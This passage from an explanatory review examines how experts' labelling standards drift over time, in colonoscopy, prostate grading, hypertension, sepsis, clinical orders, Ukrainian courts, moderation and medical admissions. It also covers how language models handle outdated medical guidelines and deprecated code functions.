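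The results with AI switched on raise a further doubt, because doctors using the system in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below their earlier rate without it. A randomised trial of the same device had found a relative increase in detection of about 20 per cent. The low assisted rate would make sense if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another possibility, that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had weakened the skills of doctors in the comparison group. The study's data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

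In a letter with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, where a clinician accepts a wrong suggestion, from skill reallocation, where clinicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably. They consider reallocation harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their own work as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

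A later Norwegian study found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one. Among experienced endoscopists, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. Among the less experienced, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases, though some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

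Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish study found no change in the number of advanced adenomas per examination. Both results are compatible with a loss confined to small growths. The Polish study is more relevant to a hospital that wants clean labels from days without AI, because its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI.

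In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), endoscopists who already found many adenomas kept improving when they worked without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, suggests that the AI system may distract doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the examinations without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The researchers did not randomise patients, so the groups may have differed. If the suggestion is right, though, records made with AI would have a better overall detection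 rate but be worse training data for finding cancer.

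## When experts change their criteria, rules and norms

The colonoscopy studies compared one group of patients with another, so a difference between the patients could be mistaken for a change in the doctors. Researchers can avoid this by having experts judge the same cases twice, years apart. P(X) is then identical both times, so any difference in the judgments comes from the experts.

### Old prostate slides, read again

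Peter Albertsen, a urologist at the University of Connecticut, and his colleagues had old prostate biopsies scored again about a decade later. Pathologists give each biopsy a Gleason score, which estimates how likely the cancer is to spread. They look for five patterns, numbered 1 to 5 from least to most aggressive, and add the number for most of the tissue to the number for the rest, so the score runs from 2 to 10. Albertsen's group collected the slides of 1,858 men who had biopsies between 1990 and 1992. In 2002–2004, a pathologist with expertise in the prostate rescored them without knowing the original scores. Condon (2005), in *Study Reviews Prostate Screening*, reported that 55 per cent of the specimens got a higher score and that the average rose from 5.95 to 6.8. A model that reproduced the old scores perfectly would have matched the new ones on at most 45 per cent of the specimens.

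In *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, Semsarian, Ma and colleagues (2023) searched for studies in which pathologists had scored the same slides at two different times. They found four, whose first authors were Chism, Smith, Albertsen and Swanson. In each, the second readers did not know the original scores.

| Study | First reading | Second reading | Second reader | Specimens | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
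| Smith | 1989–1991 | 2000 | The same two specialists as before | 23 biopsies | 8 (35%) | 2 (9%) |
| | | | | 15 removed prostates | 2 (13%) | 0 |
| Chism | 1987–1993 | 1998 | One pathologist | 23 biopsies first scored 6 | 17 (74%) | 2 (9%) |
| Albertsen | 1990–1992 | 2002–2004 | One specialist | 454 biopsies first scored 6 | 171 (38%) | 22 (5%) |
| Swanson | 1985–1995 | Not reported | One specialist | 499 removed prostates | 329 (66%) | 15 (3%) |

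In Albertsen's study, only 38 per cent of the biopsies first scored 6 received a higher score the second time, so about 61 per cent of those first given other scores must have gone up. The lowest scores had largely gone out of use. Albertsen told Condon that pathologists now almost never assign pattern 1 and seldom assign pattern 2.

Pathologists later wrote some of this drift into the criteria for pattern 4, which consensus conferences widened in 2005 and again in 2014. Semsarian and colleagues attribute the drift both to written changes like these and to unwritten shifts in pathologists' thresholds. The second readings by Smith, Chism and Albertsen were all complete before the 2005 conference, so its new criteria cannot explain their results. A hospital that updated its model only when a new guideline appeared would have missed whatever drift these three studies measured.

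### What one new reader cannot settle

Albertsen's second reader worked a decade after the first readers, but was also a specialist and one person with individual habits. Any of these differences could raise scores.

Other studies in the same review suggest that grades depend a good deal on the reader's expertise. In Sweden, 85 pathologists and trainees graded images that an expert panel had already graded. They gave too low a grade in 22.5 per cent of readings and too high a grade in 7 per cent. They worked in the same period as the panel, so a specialist who re-reads general pathologists' slides will probably raise many scores even if standards have not changed. Grades also depend on individual habits. When ten French specialists graded the same 104 cases, the share that each scored 6 or below ranged from 18.5 to 68.4 per cent. Albertsen's group could therefore have found much more or much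 less drift with a different reader.

Smith's study removes most of this doubt because the same two specialists reread their own slides after about ten years. They moved 10 of the 38 specimens to a higher category and 2 to a lower one. But the study used only three categories, and 25 of the specimens started in the lowest and could only move up. Inconsistent grading alone would therefore also have produced more rises than falls. Albertsen's 454 biopsies do not have this problem, since a score of 6 is in the middle of the scale and could move either way.

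The two studies make up for each other's main weakness. Together they show that standards very likely did change, but not by how much. Measuring the size of the change would require several of today's general pathologists and several specialists to read old and new slides mixed together.

The drift also distorts statistics about patients. Suppose 8 of 100 men with a score of 6 die of the cancer, as do 40 of 100 men with a score of 7. If pathologists had instead given a 7 to 20 of the men in the first group, including 4 of those who die, the death rate would be 5 per cent instead of 8 in the first group and 37 per cent instead of 40 in the second, although the same 48 men die. In one of Albertsen's analyses, the death rate appeared to drop by 28 per cent in a decade, and Condon reports that most of this drop could be due to the higher scores.

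### The cost of a moved threshold

If experts replace one fixed rule with another, it is possible to calculate how often a model of the old rule will disagree with them. Let f_old and f_new be the two rules, and let D be the share of current cases that they decide differently. Let ε be the share of current cases in which the model, h, departs from the old rule. Then

D − ε ≤ P(h(X) ≠ f_new(X)) ≤ D + ε

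A model that imitates the old rule perfectly disagrees with the new rule on exactly the cases in D. Each case where a model departs from the old rule can add or remove at most one disagreement with the new rule, which gives the two limits. More records from the old period reduce ε but do not change D, so as old data grows without limit, the model's disagreement with current experts approaches D.

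In November 2017, American cardiology associations lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. An estimate published alongside the guideline put the share of American adults with hypertension at about 46 per cent, up from 32 per cent under the old threshold. D is therefore about 14 per cent. A model that applied the old rule perfectly would agree with the new one for 86 per cent of adults, which sounds tolerable. But it would miss 14 of every 46 people who now qualify for the diagnosis, or 30 per cent. It would also give them a probability of hypertension near zero, because no doctor in its records had ever made the diagnosis at such readings. (A language model trained on older medical texts can repeat the old threshold for the same reason.)

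The announcement did not change anyone's blood pressure or risk of stroke. P(X) stayed the same, so importance weights would all equal 1 and leave the model unchanged.

D also depends on which patients a clinic sees. A clinic whose patients all have readings above 140/90 would find no disagreement between the old model and the new guideline. If it later accepted milder cases, disagreements would appear and seem to result from the new patients, although the cause was a rule that had changed years earlier.

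### One sepsis definition, three onset times

A written definition can leave room for several rules. Sepsis-3, the current consensus definition of sepsis, requires a suspected infection together with a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure. It does not specify when sepsis begins, which an early-warning model has to predict. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, found that some published studies date the onset from the organ failure, some from the first suspicion of infection, and some from whichever comes first. Researchers infer the suspicion from doctors' taking blood cultures and giving antibiotics, so it is itself a record of expert behaviour.

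Cohen and colleagues applied each version to intensive-care records from a Boston hospital and trained three kinds of model to predict sepsis six hours ahead. Each cell of the table gives two values for the area under the curve. The first uses the patients who were eligible under that version, and the second uses the same exclusions for all three versions.

| Onset of sepsis | Decision trees | Neural network | Survival model |
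|---|---|---|---|
| Organ failure | 0.832 → 0.832 | 0.805 → 0.796 | 0.799 → 0.785 |
| Suspected infection | 0.869 → 0.851 | 0.856 → 0.805 | 0.844 → 0.795 |
| Whichever comes first | 0.829 → 0.829 | 0.793 → 0.793 | 0.780 → 0.780 |

In the first set of figures, changing the definition moved each model's result by four to six points, slightly more than changing the model did. The worst model under the easiest definition scored higher than the best model under the hardest one. Two papers that used different definitions could therefore rank the models in the wrong order.

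Most of the gap came from differences in which patients were included. The researchers left out everyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, so a definition that sets onset earlier excludes more patients. When the exclusions were the same throughout, changing the definition moved each result by only one to two points. A change of definition can therefore also cause covariate shift, by changing which cases count as valid.

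Cohen and colleagues retrained every model for every definition, so their figures show how much a test score can change even when the model is trained on the new labels. A model still trained on the old onset time would also disagree with the new labels wherever the two definitions differ, but they did not measure that.

Doctors do not necessarily follow a definition when it changes. In *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions*, Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues (2022) asked senior doctors in a German intensive care unit to record a working diagnosis for every patient each day, and collected 7,291 questionnaires from July 2016 to July 2017. Sepsis-3 and the older definition it replaced each caught about 70 per cent of the sepsis that the doctors diagnosed, and about 55 per cent of sepsis onsets. The doctors also kept using the diagnosis "severe sepsis", which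 the questionnaire still offered although Sepsis-3 had declared the term redundant.

A model trained on either formal definition would therefore imitate these doctors poorly. The doctors agreed almost perfectly on whether a patient had sepsis but only slightly on whether they suspected an infection. The low agreement on infection is a problem for both definitions, which require one. The study covers a single surgical unit, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

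### How quickly doctors' orders change

Many changes in practice are never written into a definition or guideline. In *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, Chen, Goldstein and colleagues (2016) looked for such changes in the orders that doctors at Stanford University Hospital placed for tests, scans and drugs. Their model works like a shop's "customers who bought this also bought" list. It counts how often two items appear in a patient's record within 24 hours of each other. For a new patient, it takes everything recorded in the first four hours and ranks 1,270 possible orders by how often they accompany those items. The researchers then compared the ranking with the orders doctors placed over the next 24 hours.

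All the test patients came to the hospital in 2013. Only the years of the training data differed:

| | Trained on 2009 | Trained on 2012 | Trained on 2009–2012 | Trained on 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the training data | 10,727 | 12,503 | 34,812 | 11,278 |
| Area under the curve | 0.888 | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.924 |
| Share of the top ten suggestions that doctors ordered | 29.8% | 36.8% | 35.4% | 38.0% |
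| Recall, weighted towards rarer orders | 2.4% | 13.4% | 12.2% | 16.5% |

The 2009 model was only slightly worse by area under the curve, but it found less than a fifth as many of the rarer orders, which are specific to a patient's condition and are the ones a doctor might need help with. The area under the curve differed little because it covers the full list of candidates, most of which are easy to rule out in any year.

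The group later repeated the comparison with smaller amounts of data. One month of records from 2012 predicted the orders of 2013 better than twelve months from 2009, with an area under the curve of 0.91 against 0.88. Adding the older years to the 2012 data helped only if the model gave old records less weight, and this worked best when a record's weight halved roughly every four months. At that rate, a year-old record counts for one eighth as much as a new one, and a three-year-old record for about one five-hundredth. Four years of data then have about the same total weight as six months of records at full weight.

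This four-month half-life describes how useful an old record is when newer ones are available, for one system at one hospital. It doesn't mean that a trained model loses half its usefulness every four months. A model trained on 2009 data still did better in 2013 than the hospital's order sets, the standard lists that human experts had written, which reached 0.81.

Some practices changed much less than others. Chen, Goldstein and colleagues compared the lists of typical orders from 2009 and 2012 for each common diagnosis, scoring their overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical lists). Admissions for chemotherapy scored 0.67, pneumonia 0.35 and joint pain 0.29. A single half-life for a whole hospital is therefore too short for some diagnoses and too long for others.

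Some of this drift has causes other than a change in medical judgment. In 2009, the orders for pneumonia included influenza tests and the antiviral drug oseltamivir because of the swine flu pandemic. By 2012 the pandemic had passed and antibiotics headed the list. The hospital also replaced one laboratory test for respiratory viruses with another, which changed the name of the order but barely affected the decision behind it. Between 29 and 41 per cent of the clinicians who placed orders in a given year had placed none the year before, so some of the drift may come from new clinicians rather than from anyone changing their mind. A model that predicts orders fails in all these cases, but only a change in judgment is a reason to think that the old orders were wrong.

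### Ukrainian courts before and during the war

Legislators can change the rule for judges in a single vote, so courts should provide clear examples of abrupt drift. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, used about 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: 2008–2013, before the war; 2014–2021, after Russia annexed Crimea; and 2022–2026, after the full-scale invasion. Ovcharov trained language models on one period at a time and tested each on all three. The models had to predict, from the part of a decision that sets out the facts, whether the court granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it.

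The table shows the results for one of them, the smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa, a general multilingual model. The scores are macro-F1, out of 100. For each outcome, macro-F1 combines the share of the model's predictions that were right with the share of real cases it found. It then averages the results over the three outcomes.

| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
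|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

Ovcharov emphasises that the pre-war model loses 20.3 points between the first period and the last, and that a larger version loses 27.2. Part of this loss occurs because the wartime decisions are harder for every model to predict, including the one trained on them, which reaches only 60.3. The pre-war model scores 13.4 points below that model, and this gap is the loss from outdated training. The other 6.9 points reflect harder cases. For the larger version, the same calculation attributes 18.1 points to outdated training and 9.1 to difficulty.

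In the first column, the model trained on wartime decisions does slightly better on pre-war decisions than the model trained on them. This is harder to reconcile with a change in how judges decide. If courts had begun to decide the same kinds of case differently, the wartime model should do badly on pre-war decisions, just as the pre-war model does badly on wartime ones. Ovcharov's explanation is that legal language is additive, meaning that new laws and terms join the old ones without replacing them. In that case, the pre-war model fails mainly because wartime decisions contain cases and wording that were not in its training data, and much of what Ovcharov calls concept drift in the title would be covariate shift.

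The study does not separate changes in the mix of cases from changes in how judges decided them, and the mix certainly changed. A companion paper by Ovcharov, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), mentions that about 40 courts in occupied territory stopped operating under Ukrainian jurisdiction after 2014. Ovcharov also points to new crimes such as collaborating with the enemy, but the dataset contains civil and commercial cases, so these can explain little of the drop.

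These results also call for caution because they come from a preprint by a single author. A program assigned the labels by searching the text for set phrases, and Ovcharov concedes that its mistakes could differ between periods. In the two later periods, the dataset contains equal numbers of granted, partly granted and dismissed claims, although these outcomes are not equally common in real courts. That hides any real change in how often claims succeed. The preprint also gives two sets of scores for models tested on their own period, and these differ by up to three points.

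The simplest model in the comparison, a classifier based on word counts, was also the strongest. When trained on the same period, it scored 86.5 on pre-war cases and 69.3 on wartime cases, far above any of the language models. It uses the whole text, while the language models use only the first 512 word fragments, and Ovcharov suggests that it may pick up phrases that reveal the outcome. In his earlier work, this method also lost 27.9 points from the first period to the last. If it relied partly on such phrases, some of that loss comes from changes in how courts write rather than in what they decide.

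One result does fit the derivation above. Ovcharov trained a model first on Swiss court decisions and then on pre-war Ukrainian ones. Its scores rose in every period, but the drop from the first period to the last stayed about the same, at 21.3 points. The extra data improved the model's reading of legal text but contained no information about wartime Ukraine.

### Moderators and their communities

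A platform can suddenly change the rules its content moderators apply. In January 2025, Meta relaxed its policy on hateful conduct, allowing some kinds of posts that its moderators had been removing from Facebook and Instagram. A model trained on the earlier removals would have kept flagging such posts.

Studies that follow the same moderators through such a change are scarce, but differences between communities suggest how much the norms matter. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (Ye, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) covers 1.8 million comments from 56 communities on the discussion site Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community under its own rules. For example, one community exists to give medical advice, while a fitness community forbids it. The share of comments that moderators removed ranged from zero to almost 22 per cent. All the comments date from the same three weeks, so none of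 this variation is drift, but it shows that P(E | X) depends on the community. A community that adopted another's rules would therefore go through a correspondingly large change.

Ye and colleagues also tested classifiers that other researchers had trained to recognise offensive language on Twitter. The best one had a macro-F1 of 81 on its original test data and 79 on Reddit comments labelled for offensiveness, so moving to a new site did little harm. Its score fell to 48 when the task was to predict which comments Reddit's moderators had removed. Moderators also remove advertising and off-topic remarks, and about 72 per cent of the removed comments that Ye and colleagues checked by hand were not offensive.

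However, the fall from 79 to 48 overstates the effect of the norms. Models trained directly on the moderators' decisions scored only about 50, partly because removals are rare. Some of the difficulty must come from hidden context, such as the rest of the conversation. Some probably also comes from rule-breaking comments that no moderator saw, because these are recorded as comments the moderators chose to keep.

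### The selectors at St George's

Experts can also fail to change when the norms around them do. In the late 1970s, Geoffrey Franglen, who helped select students at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first screening of applications. He studied how the human selectors scored applicants and adjusted the program until it agreed with them in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. By 1982 it screened all initial applications. The program gave lower scores to women and people whose names looked non-European.

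Two lecturers at the school reported the problem in 1986, and the Commission for Racial Equality later found that the school had discriminated. Lowry and Macpherson reported in the British Medical Journal in 1988 that up to 60 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or origin. They also stressed that the program had only reproduced bias already in the admissions system.

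Franglen wrote the program's rules by hand, but he built it to imitate recorded decisions, so it inherited their faults as a trained model would. Britain had outlawed such discrimination in the mid-1970s. The standard for a right decision changed, but the selectors' P(E | X) apparently stayed much the same, so there was no concept drift to detect. High agreement with the selectors did not rule out discrimination either. The school received a couple of thousand applications a year, of which 60 is about 3 per cent. A program free of discrimination might have agreed with the selectors only a few points less often, and it would have scored lower on Franglen's measure.

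The program had one advantage over the selectors in that investigators could read its rules and see how much a name counted against an applicant. Forty years of similar decisions by people would have left no comparable evidence.

### Old experts or current ones

When experts have changed their standards, the builders of a model have to decide whether it should imitate earlier or current experts. The case for imitating current experts is strongest where the rule determines the right answer. A moderator who removes a post that today's policy allows has made a mistake, however sensible the old policy was. In law, however, a court that hears a dispute in 2024 about a contract from 2012 may have to apply the law of 2012. A model trained to imitate judges therefore needs the date of the events as an input, and it may need to keep the old rule as well as the new one.

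Current experts are also the obvious ones to imitate when other people act on the label. Doctors interpret a Gleason score by the current scale when they choose a treatment. A model that scored like a pathologist in 1990 would give a 6 to many tumours that a pathologist today would give a 7, and some of those patients might get too little treatment.

But a change in standards is not always an improvement. Albertsen pointed out that pathologists have little incentive to give a low score, because colleagues often revise scores upwards once they can examine the whole prostate after surgery. In an editorial accompanying his study, three doctors linked the higher scores to the overdetection and overtreatment of prostate cancer. Retraining on recent labels would build the tendency towards higher scores into the model. Old labels are also useful because researchers know what happened to the patients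 over the following decades, and they need a scale that stays the same to tell whether treatment has improved.

If there is a measurable outcome, builders can test both groups' rules against what happened to the patients. But even good outcome data may not settle which label is right. Some doctors now propose that pathologists stop using the word "cancer" for tumours with a Gleason score of 6. In the studies that Semsarian and colleagues reviewed, between 0 and 6 per cent of men who chose monitoring over immediate treatment had died of prostate cancer after 15 years. Opponents reply that these tumours look the same under the microscope as more dangerous ones, that a biopsy can miss a worse tumour nearby, and that patients may skip check-ups if they aren't told they have cancer. The two sides disagree less about the death rate than about what the word should mean and how patients will react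 to it. If the proposal succeeds, every model trained to call such slides cancer will be out of date, however well it predicts survival.

Builders could also select experts by their results instead of by date. An Atlas of Science summary of the Stanford order recommender leaves open whether past practice represents "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob". To address this, a dataset described in a Stanford Health Care research summary was used to learn order patterns separately from clinicians whose patients died less often than expected and from those whose patients died more often. This improves on copying everyone if the expected death rates are right. If they depend only on what is in the chart, a doctor who regularly treats patients sicker than their charts suggest will look like a bad doctor, and the model will learn to avoid that doctor's decisions.

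## When expert knowledge is superseded

Selecting doctors by their results helps only if some of them already follow the better practice. Sometimes nearly the whole profession follows a worse one until a trial shows that it is worse. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give an example from intensive care in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*. Doctors thought, based on earlier evidence, that critically ill patients benefited from strict blood sugar control. In 2009, the NICE-SUGAR trial found that strict control led to more deaths than conventional control.

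A model trained on decisions from before the trial would recommend strict control. It would disagree with current doctors, just as a moderation model that applies last year's policy would disagree with current moderators. But the old medical decisions were also worse for patients, so a model that copies them faithfully would be wrong about which treatment is better, as well as about what current experts would decide.

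The trial did not change how patients respond to insulin. Strict control was presumably just as dangerous in 2005, when the model's recommendations would have matched those of most doctors. So the model's correctness was low long before its agreement with doctors fell. With the sepsis alert in 2020, by contrast, the link between fever and bacterial infection itself changed.

Some superseded decisions were reasonable when doctors made them. Wu and colleagues mention patients with both HIV and hepatitis C, whose treatment has moved from combinations based on the drug ribavirin to safer and more effective ones. Ribavirin may have been the best choice available before the newer drugs existed, but a model that still recommends it is giving bad advice.

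### Old and new advice in the same model

A language model learns from decades of textbooks, articles, guidelines and web pages, which contain both the old advice and the new. If the text does not reveal the year of writing, the year is a hidden context, like the patient's appearance in the emergency department, and the model learns an average over all years. Suppose 300 passages recommend strict control and 100 advise against it. The loss is lowest if the model gives the old advice a probability of 75 per cent, and a model that always outputs its most probable answer will then give the old advice every time. Another year of text might add 50 passages with the new advice, but the old advice would still have a probability of 67 per cent. A training cutoff, the date of the latest text in the training data, is therefore not enough to tell which version a model will give. (Real training is less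 simple, because developers filter the text and train the model further on selected examples.)

Old advice may appear more often in training data than newer advice because it has had longer to spread. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched the public training data of the language model OLMo 2 for the titles of reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the evidence on medical questions and updates its conclusions. Titles of older reviews generally appeared more often. This is only rough evidence about the advice itself, since an updated Cochrane review often keeps its title and a text may mention an old review to correct it.

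Vladika and colleagues also tested eight models on 512 questions for which a later Cochrane review had changed the verdict. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Six models matched the outdated verdicts slightly better than the latest ones, but every macro-F1 score was between 26 and 37 out of 100, and random guessing would give about 33. OLMo 2 matched the latest verdicts better, by 2.9 points, even though older reviews were more prominent in its training data. The results therefore give little support to the idea that frequency in the training data alone decides which verdict a model gives.

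The evidence about cutoffs is stronger. On a larger set of 16,501 questions, five models scored lower on average for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. Vladika and colleagues give 2023 as the cutoff for all their models, which could explain lower scores for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2017 to 2022.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. Their benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions about real changes between two versions of a guideline. They used language models to link successive guidelines by the same organisation, extract the differences and write the questions. Each question names the year of a guideline and offers the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

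Models chose the current guideline's advice less often when the guideline was more recent. The decline was roughly linear, with no sharp drop at each model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because newer guidance appears less often in the training data, although questions about newer guidelines might also be harder. Models should still get some questions about guidelines issued after the cutoff right, because a guideline usually follows trials that are already published, and a model can guess from the options.

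### Accepting new advice and rejecting old advice

Wu and colleagues built the DriftMedQA benchmark from 195 recommendations in HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025. For each recommendation, they wrote an incompatible version to stand for outdated advice, for example by moving a blood-sugar threshold, changing the age range or replacing the treatment. A language model then placed each version in 11 short clinical scenarios, ten of which involved a social or psychological factor, such as a patient who has already settled on a diagnosis. Seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in each of the 4,290 scenarios.

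GPT-4o endorsed the current advice in 90 per cent of cases but rejected the outdated advice in only 39.5 per cent. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 92 and 27.8 per cent. Since GPT-4o endorsed the other 60.5 per cent of the outdated versions, it must have endorsed both incompatible versions in at least half of the pairs (90 + 60.5 − 100 = 50.5).

These scores depend partly on how readily a model endorses advice of any kind. A model that endorsed everything would score 100 per cent on current advice and zero on outdated advice. Ministral-8B tended to reject both kinds. It rejected 80 per cent of the outdated versions, but its average score over both tasks was at most 60 per cent, so it endorsed no more than about 40 per cent of the current ones.

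Wu and colleagues wrote the outdated recommendations in DriftMedQA themselves, so some may never have been real medical advice. A model that endorses one is not necessarily reproducing an old guideline. DriftMedQA is therefore stronger evidence that models accept plausible but wrong recommendations than that they favor outdated practice.

TempoMed-Bench avoids this problem by using advice from real guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current advice in 70.7 per cent of answers, the outdated advice in 15.1 per cent and the two invented wrong answers in 2.9 per cent combined. It therefore chose the outdated advice about ten times as often as the average invented option. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B chose the current advice in 54.9 per cent, the outdated advice in 25.3 per cent and the two invented options in 14.0 per cent combined. When the models were wrong, they disproportionately chose advice that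 experts once gave. Some of this may be because the outdated option resembles the current one more closely than the invented options do.

### A year in the prompt

If a model has learned both the old and current versions of a guideline, stating the year might be enough to select the right one. The old version is still needed to judge, for example, a doctor's 2015 decision by the guideline that applied then. Guan and colleagues tested whether stating the year works by replacing the current guideline's year in each question with the older version's year. Accuracy on these historical questions was 25 to 54 per cent of accuracy on the current ones.

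Naming a year in the prompt is therefore an unreliable way to recover old advice. Whether it helps a model give current advice is less clear, because Guan and colleagues also named a year in their questions about current guidelines and had no undated questions for comparison. Adding today's date to a prompt cannot supply guidance that was missing from the training data.

In a second test, Guan and colleagues asked models whether an old or a new statement agreed with the most recent guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A model should accept the old statement until the guideline changed and the new one afterwards. GPT-5 produced this pattern in 3.6 per cent of cases, GPT-4.1 in 1.8 per cent and three smaller models in none.

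These figures may understate the models' ability. The full pattern requires 54 correct answers, two for each year. If a single mistake breaks it, a model with an independent 95 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would complete it only 6 per cent of the time. The pattern also requires the model to accept the old statement in years before the old guideline existed. Still, in 12.7 per cent of cases GPT-5 accepted the new statement and rejected the old one in every year, which suggests that it had learned the current advice but ignored the date.

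### Putting the new guidance in the prompt

Another common remedy is retrieval, in which a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Vladika and colleagues added the abstract of the first result from PubMed, a database of medical publications. This raised the scores of five models on the changed questions by 3 to 16 points, but none scored above 43. The first result may not be the latest review, so a more careful search would probably do better.

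Wu and colleagues added to each prompt the two closest matches from a collection of only the 195 current recommendations. The matches included the right recommendation 92 per cent of the time. Every model they tested this way endorsed current advice more often, but Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B became worse at rejecting outdated advice. Among the pairs where Llama-3-8B endorsed at least one version, the share where it endorsed both rose from 45 to 70 per cent. The models may have missed a changed threshold or age range and treated a retrieved recommendation on the same topic as support for the outdated version.

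Guan and colleagues gave two models access to agentic search tools, which let a model choose its own searches. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Search tool | Current guidance | Historical guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.10 | 27.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.90 | 30.93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.20 | 29.56 |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.70 | 37.73 |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.30 | 51.87 |
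| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.55 | 43.62 |

The effects ranged from a loss of 3.15 percentage points for GPT-5 with Biomni on current guidance to a gain of 14.14 points for GPT-5 with ToolUniverse on historical guidance. With 721 questions, a score near 80 per cent has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the losses may be due to chance. The 14.14-point gain is too large to be due to chance, but GPT-5 with ToolUniverse still got almost half of the historical answers wrong. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the tool found the right guideline, but a web search added documents that conflicted with it.

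Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, built the ChronoEvo benchmark to test whether models can use the right evidence when they don't have to search for it. They started from the guideline histories behind TempoMed-Bench and kept pairs in which the later guideline directly revised the earlier one and both were available in full. GPT-5 extracted 1,849 possible changes in recommendations, and 1,709 remained after a separate check, also by GPT-5.

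In the main test, each of 14 models received the old recommendation, the relevant evidence from the new guideline and the year of each, and had to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 then judged whether the answer recognised the revision, whether it was clinically correct and whether it incorporated every clinically important part of the change. The table shows the percentage of answers that met each standard for four of the models:

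| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

The large gap between recognition and full incorporation arose mostly because answers left out or misstated some detail of the new advice, such as a condition on who should receive a treatment. The prompt asked for a direct and concise recommendation, which may have encouraged omissions, and models were less likely to incorporate long recommendations in full. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in only 5.9 per cent of its answers. Almost a third of the revisions were additions, with no earlier recommendation to displace.

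Missing details can still matter. Two physicians checked 300 answers and judged 144 incomplete. Of these, 61 were clinically wrong and 83 were acceptable. The physicians disagreed with GPT-5 about clinical correctness in about 10 per cent of the 300 cases, so the 8.4 per cent error rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is approximate.

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to prioritise the new evidence. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9 to 4.3 per cent, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2 to 82.6 per cent, but the share that fully incorporated the new evidence barely changed. Prompting can therefore reduce reliance on old advice, but it does not make a model fully apply a complicated revision.

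### Calls to outdated library functions

Programmers' code also records expert decisions, and much of it relies on libraries, which are collections of functions that other programs can call. When a library's maintainers deprecate a function, they advise programmers to stop using it and often name a replacement. Their reasons range from bugs to tidier code, so calling a deprecated function is not always a mistake. The function usually keeps working until the maintainers remove it, after which calls to it fail.

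Calls to deprecated functions remain common partly because programmers leave working code alone. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025), a paper on correcting such calls in language models' output, cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22 per cent of deprecated uses. A model can therefore keep learning the old functions from code still in use.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026) show in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* how deprecated and current versions of a function coexist in a model. In one example, they generated five completions of the same piece of code, of which one used the deprecated function torch.norm, one used its replacement, torch.linalg.norm, and three solved the problem in other ways. From 145 such replacements in eight Python libraries, they collected more than 7,000 cases in which one of three small coding models produced a deprecated call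 in at least one of five attempts.

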